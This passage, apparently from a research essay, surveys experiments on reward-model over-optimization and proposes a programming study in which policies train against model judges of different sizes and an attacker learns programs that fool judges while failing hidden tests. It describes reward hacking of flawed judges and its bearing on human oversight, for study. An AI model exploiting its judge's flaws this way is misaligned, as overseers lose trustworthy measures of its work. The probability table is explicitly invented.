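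Writing down a rule in advance doesn't remove all judgment. One of Wang's rules implied that policy size mattered only with the strongest judge. Wang rejected that conclusion because the effect disappeared at a lower threshold, which was also fixed beforehand. Since the rule was on record, readers can see that Wang departed from it and decide whether they agree.

The table compares the main kinds of experiment. Optimizer strength here includes both how hard a system is optimized and how well it can pursue a high score.

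| Experiment | What it varies | Main obstacle to extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests of moral understanding | Neither | Nobody searches for high-scoring mistakes |
| Over-optimization against a gold reward | Both, counting the proxy as the judge | The gold labels are correct by definition |
| Small agents with flawed rewards | Optimizer strength | Researchers designed the flaws |
| People with a few minutes to check answers or programs | Optimizer strength, before and after training | The judges' ability and time stay the same |
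| Weak-to-strong training | Judge weakness | Little optimization against the trained student |
| Guards and Houdinis, by Engels and colleagues | Both | No training against the Guards |
| Attacks on Go programs | Both | The attacker learns the true result of every game |
| Stories judged by models, by Raychev and colleagues | Both | The gold judge may fail on heavily optimized stories |
| Mathematics judged by models, by Wang | Both | Small models, and only one judge smaller than its policy |

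### An experiment with these features

Programming would suit a fuller experiment. Hidden tests can measure whether a program works, and unlike a gold reward model, they don't depend on the program resembling earlier ones. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Researchers collect 5,000 programming problems, each with at least 100 hidden tests, and set aside 500 problems for evaluation. A program's true value is the share of hidden tests it passes.
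2. They train four judges from one model family, with 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. Each learns from the same 50,000 pairs of ordinary programs, labelled by which program passed more tests. After that, the judges see only the problem and the program.
3. They train policies of the same four sizes against every judge, three times per combination, which makes 48 runs. Another 12 runs serve as controls and reward the policies directly for passing hidden tests.
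4. They pause every run at 20 nats. People who expect robustness and people who expect fragility each write down probabilities for the true scores at 40 and 80 nats. Training then continues to 80 nats.
5. A separate attacker learns to write programs that the judges rate highly but that fail most hidden tests. Unlike the policies in the 48 main runs, it receives the test results. Researchers count how often those policies come to use the attacker's tricks.
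6. Thirty programmers judge 40 programs each, with ten minutes per program. The programs come equally from policies at 0, 20 and 80 nats, so there are 400 verdicts at each level and a standard error of about 2.5 points at most. Researchers check whether the same bad programs mislead the people and the model judges.

The robust hypothesis predicts that true scores will peak at higher divergence with larger judges, and that larger policies won't cancel this gain. The fragile hypothesis predicts that true scores will eventually collapse even with the largest judge, and that larger policies will find the attacker's tricks sooner.

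Suppose the largest policy passes 40% of hidden tests before training and 70% after the control training. With the largest judge, the two sides might assign these probabilities to its score at 80 nats:

| Hidden tests passed | Probability if robust | Probability if fragile | Robustness afterwards, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 0.60 | 0.15 | 80% |
| 20% to just under 60% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 46% |
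| Under 20% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 17% |

These probabilities are invented, and the real ones should come from the two sides in step 4. In this example, a score under 20% would be strong evidence against robustness, and a score of 60% or more would be strong evidence against fragility. If the control runs also collapsed, the judge's flaws would no longer be the obvious explanation, and the result should not change anyone's mind much.

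The table also assumes that fragility would be visible at this scale. If half the probability of fragility is for a kind that would not be visible, a score of 60% or more raises the probability of robustness only to 62%. That probability would be lower still for human values as a whole, since a judge could learn what makes a program work without learning what makes a life go well.

The programmers' verdicts would help show how far the result applies to human oversight. If the programs that misled the largest judge seldom misled people, the judge's failure would be poor evidence that people would fail in the same way. If people accepted mostly the same bad programs, researchers would have better reason to use model judges in the next experiment, where checking every output by hand would cost too much.
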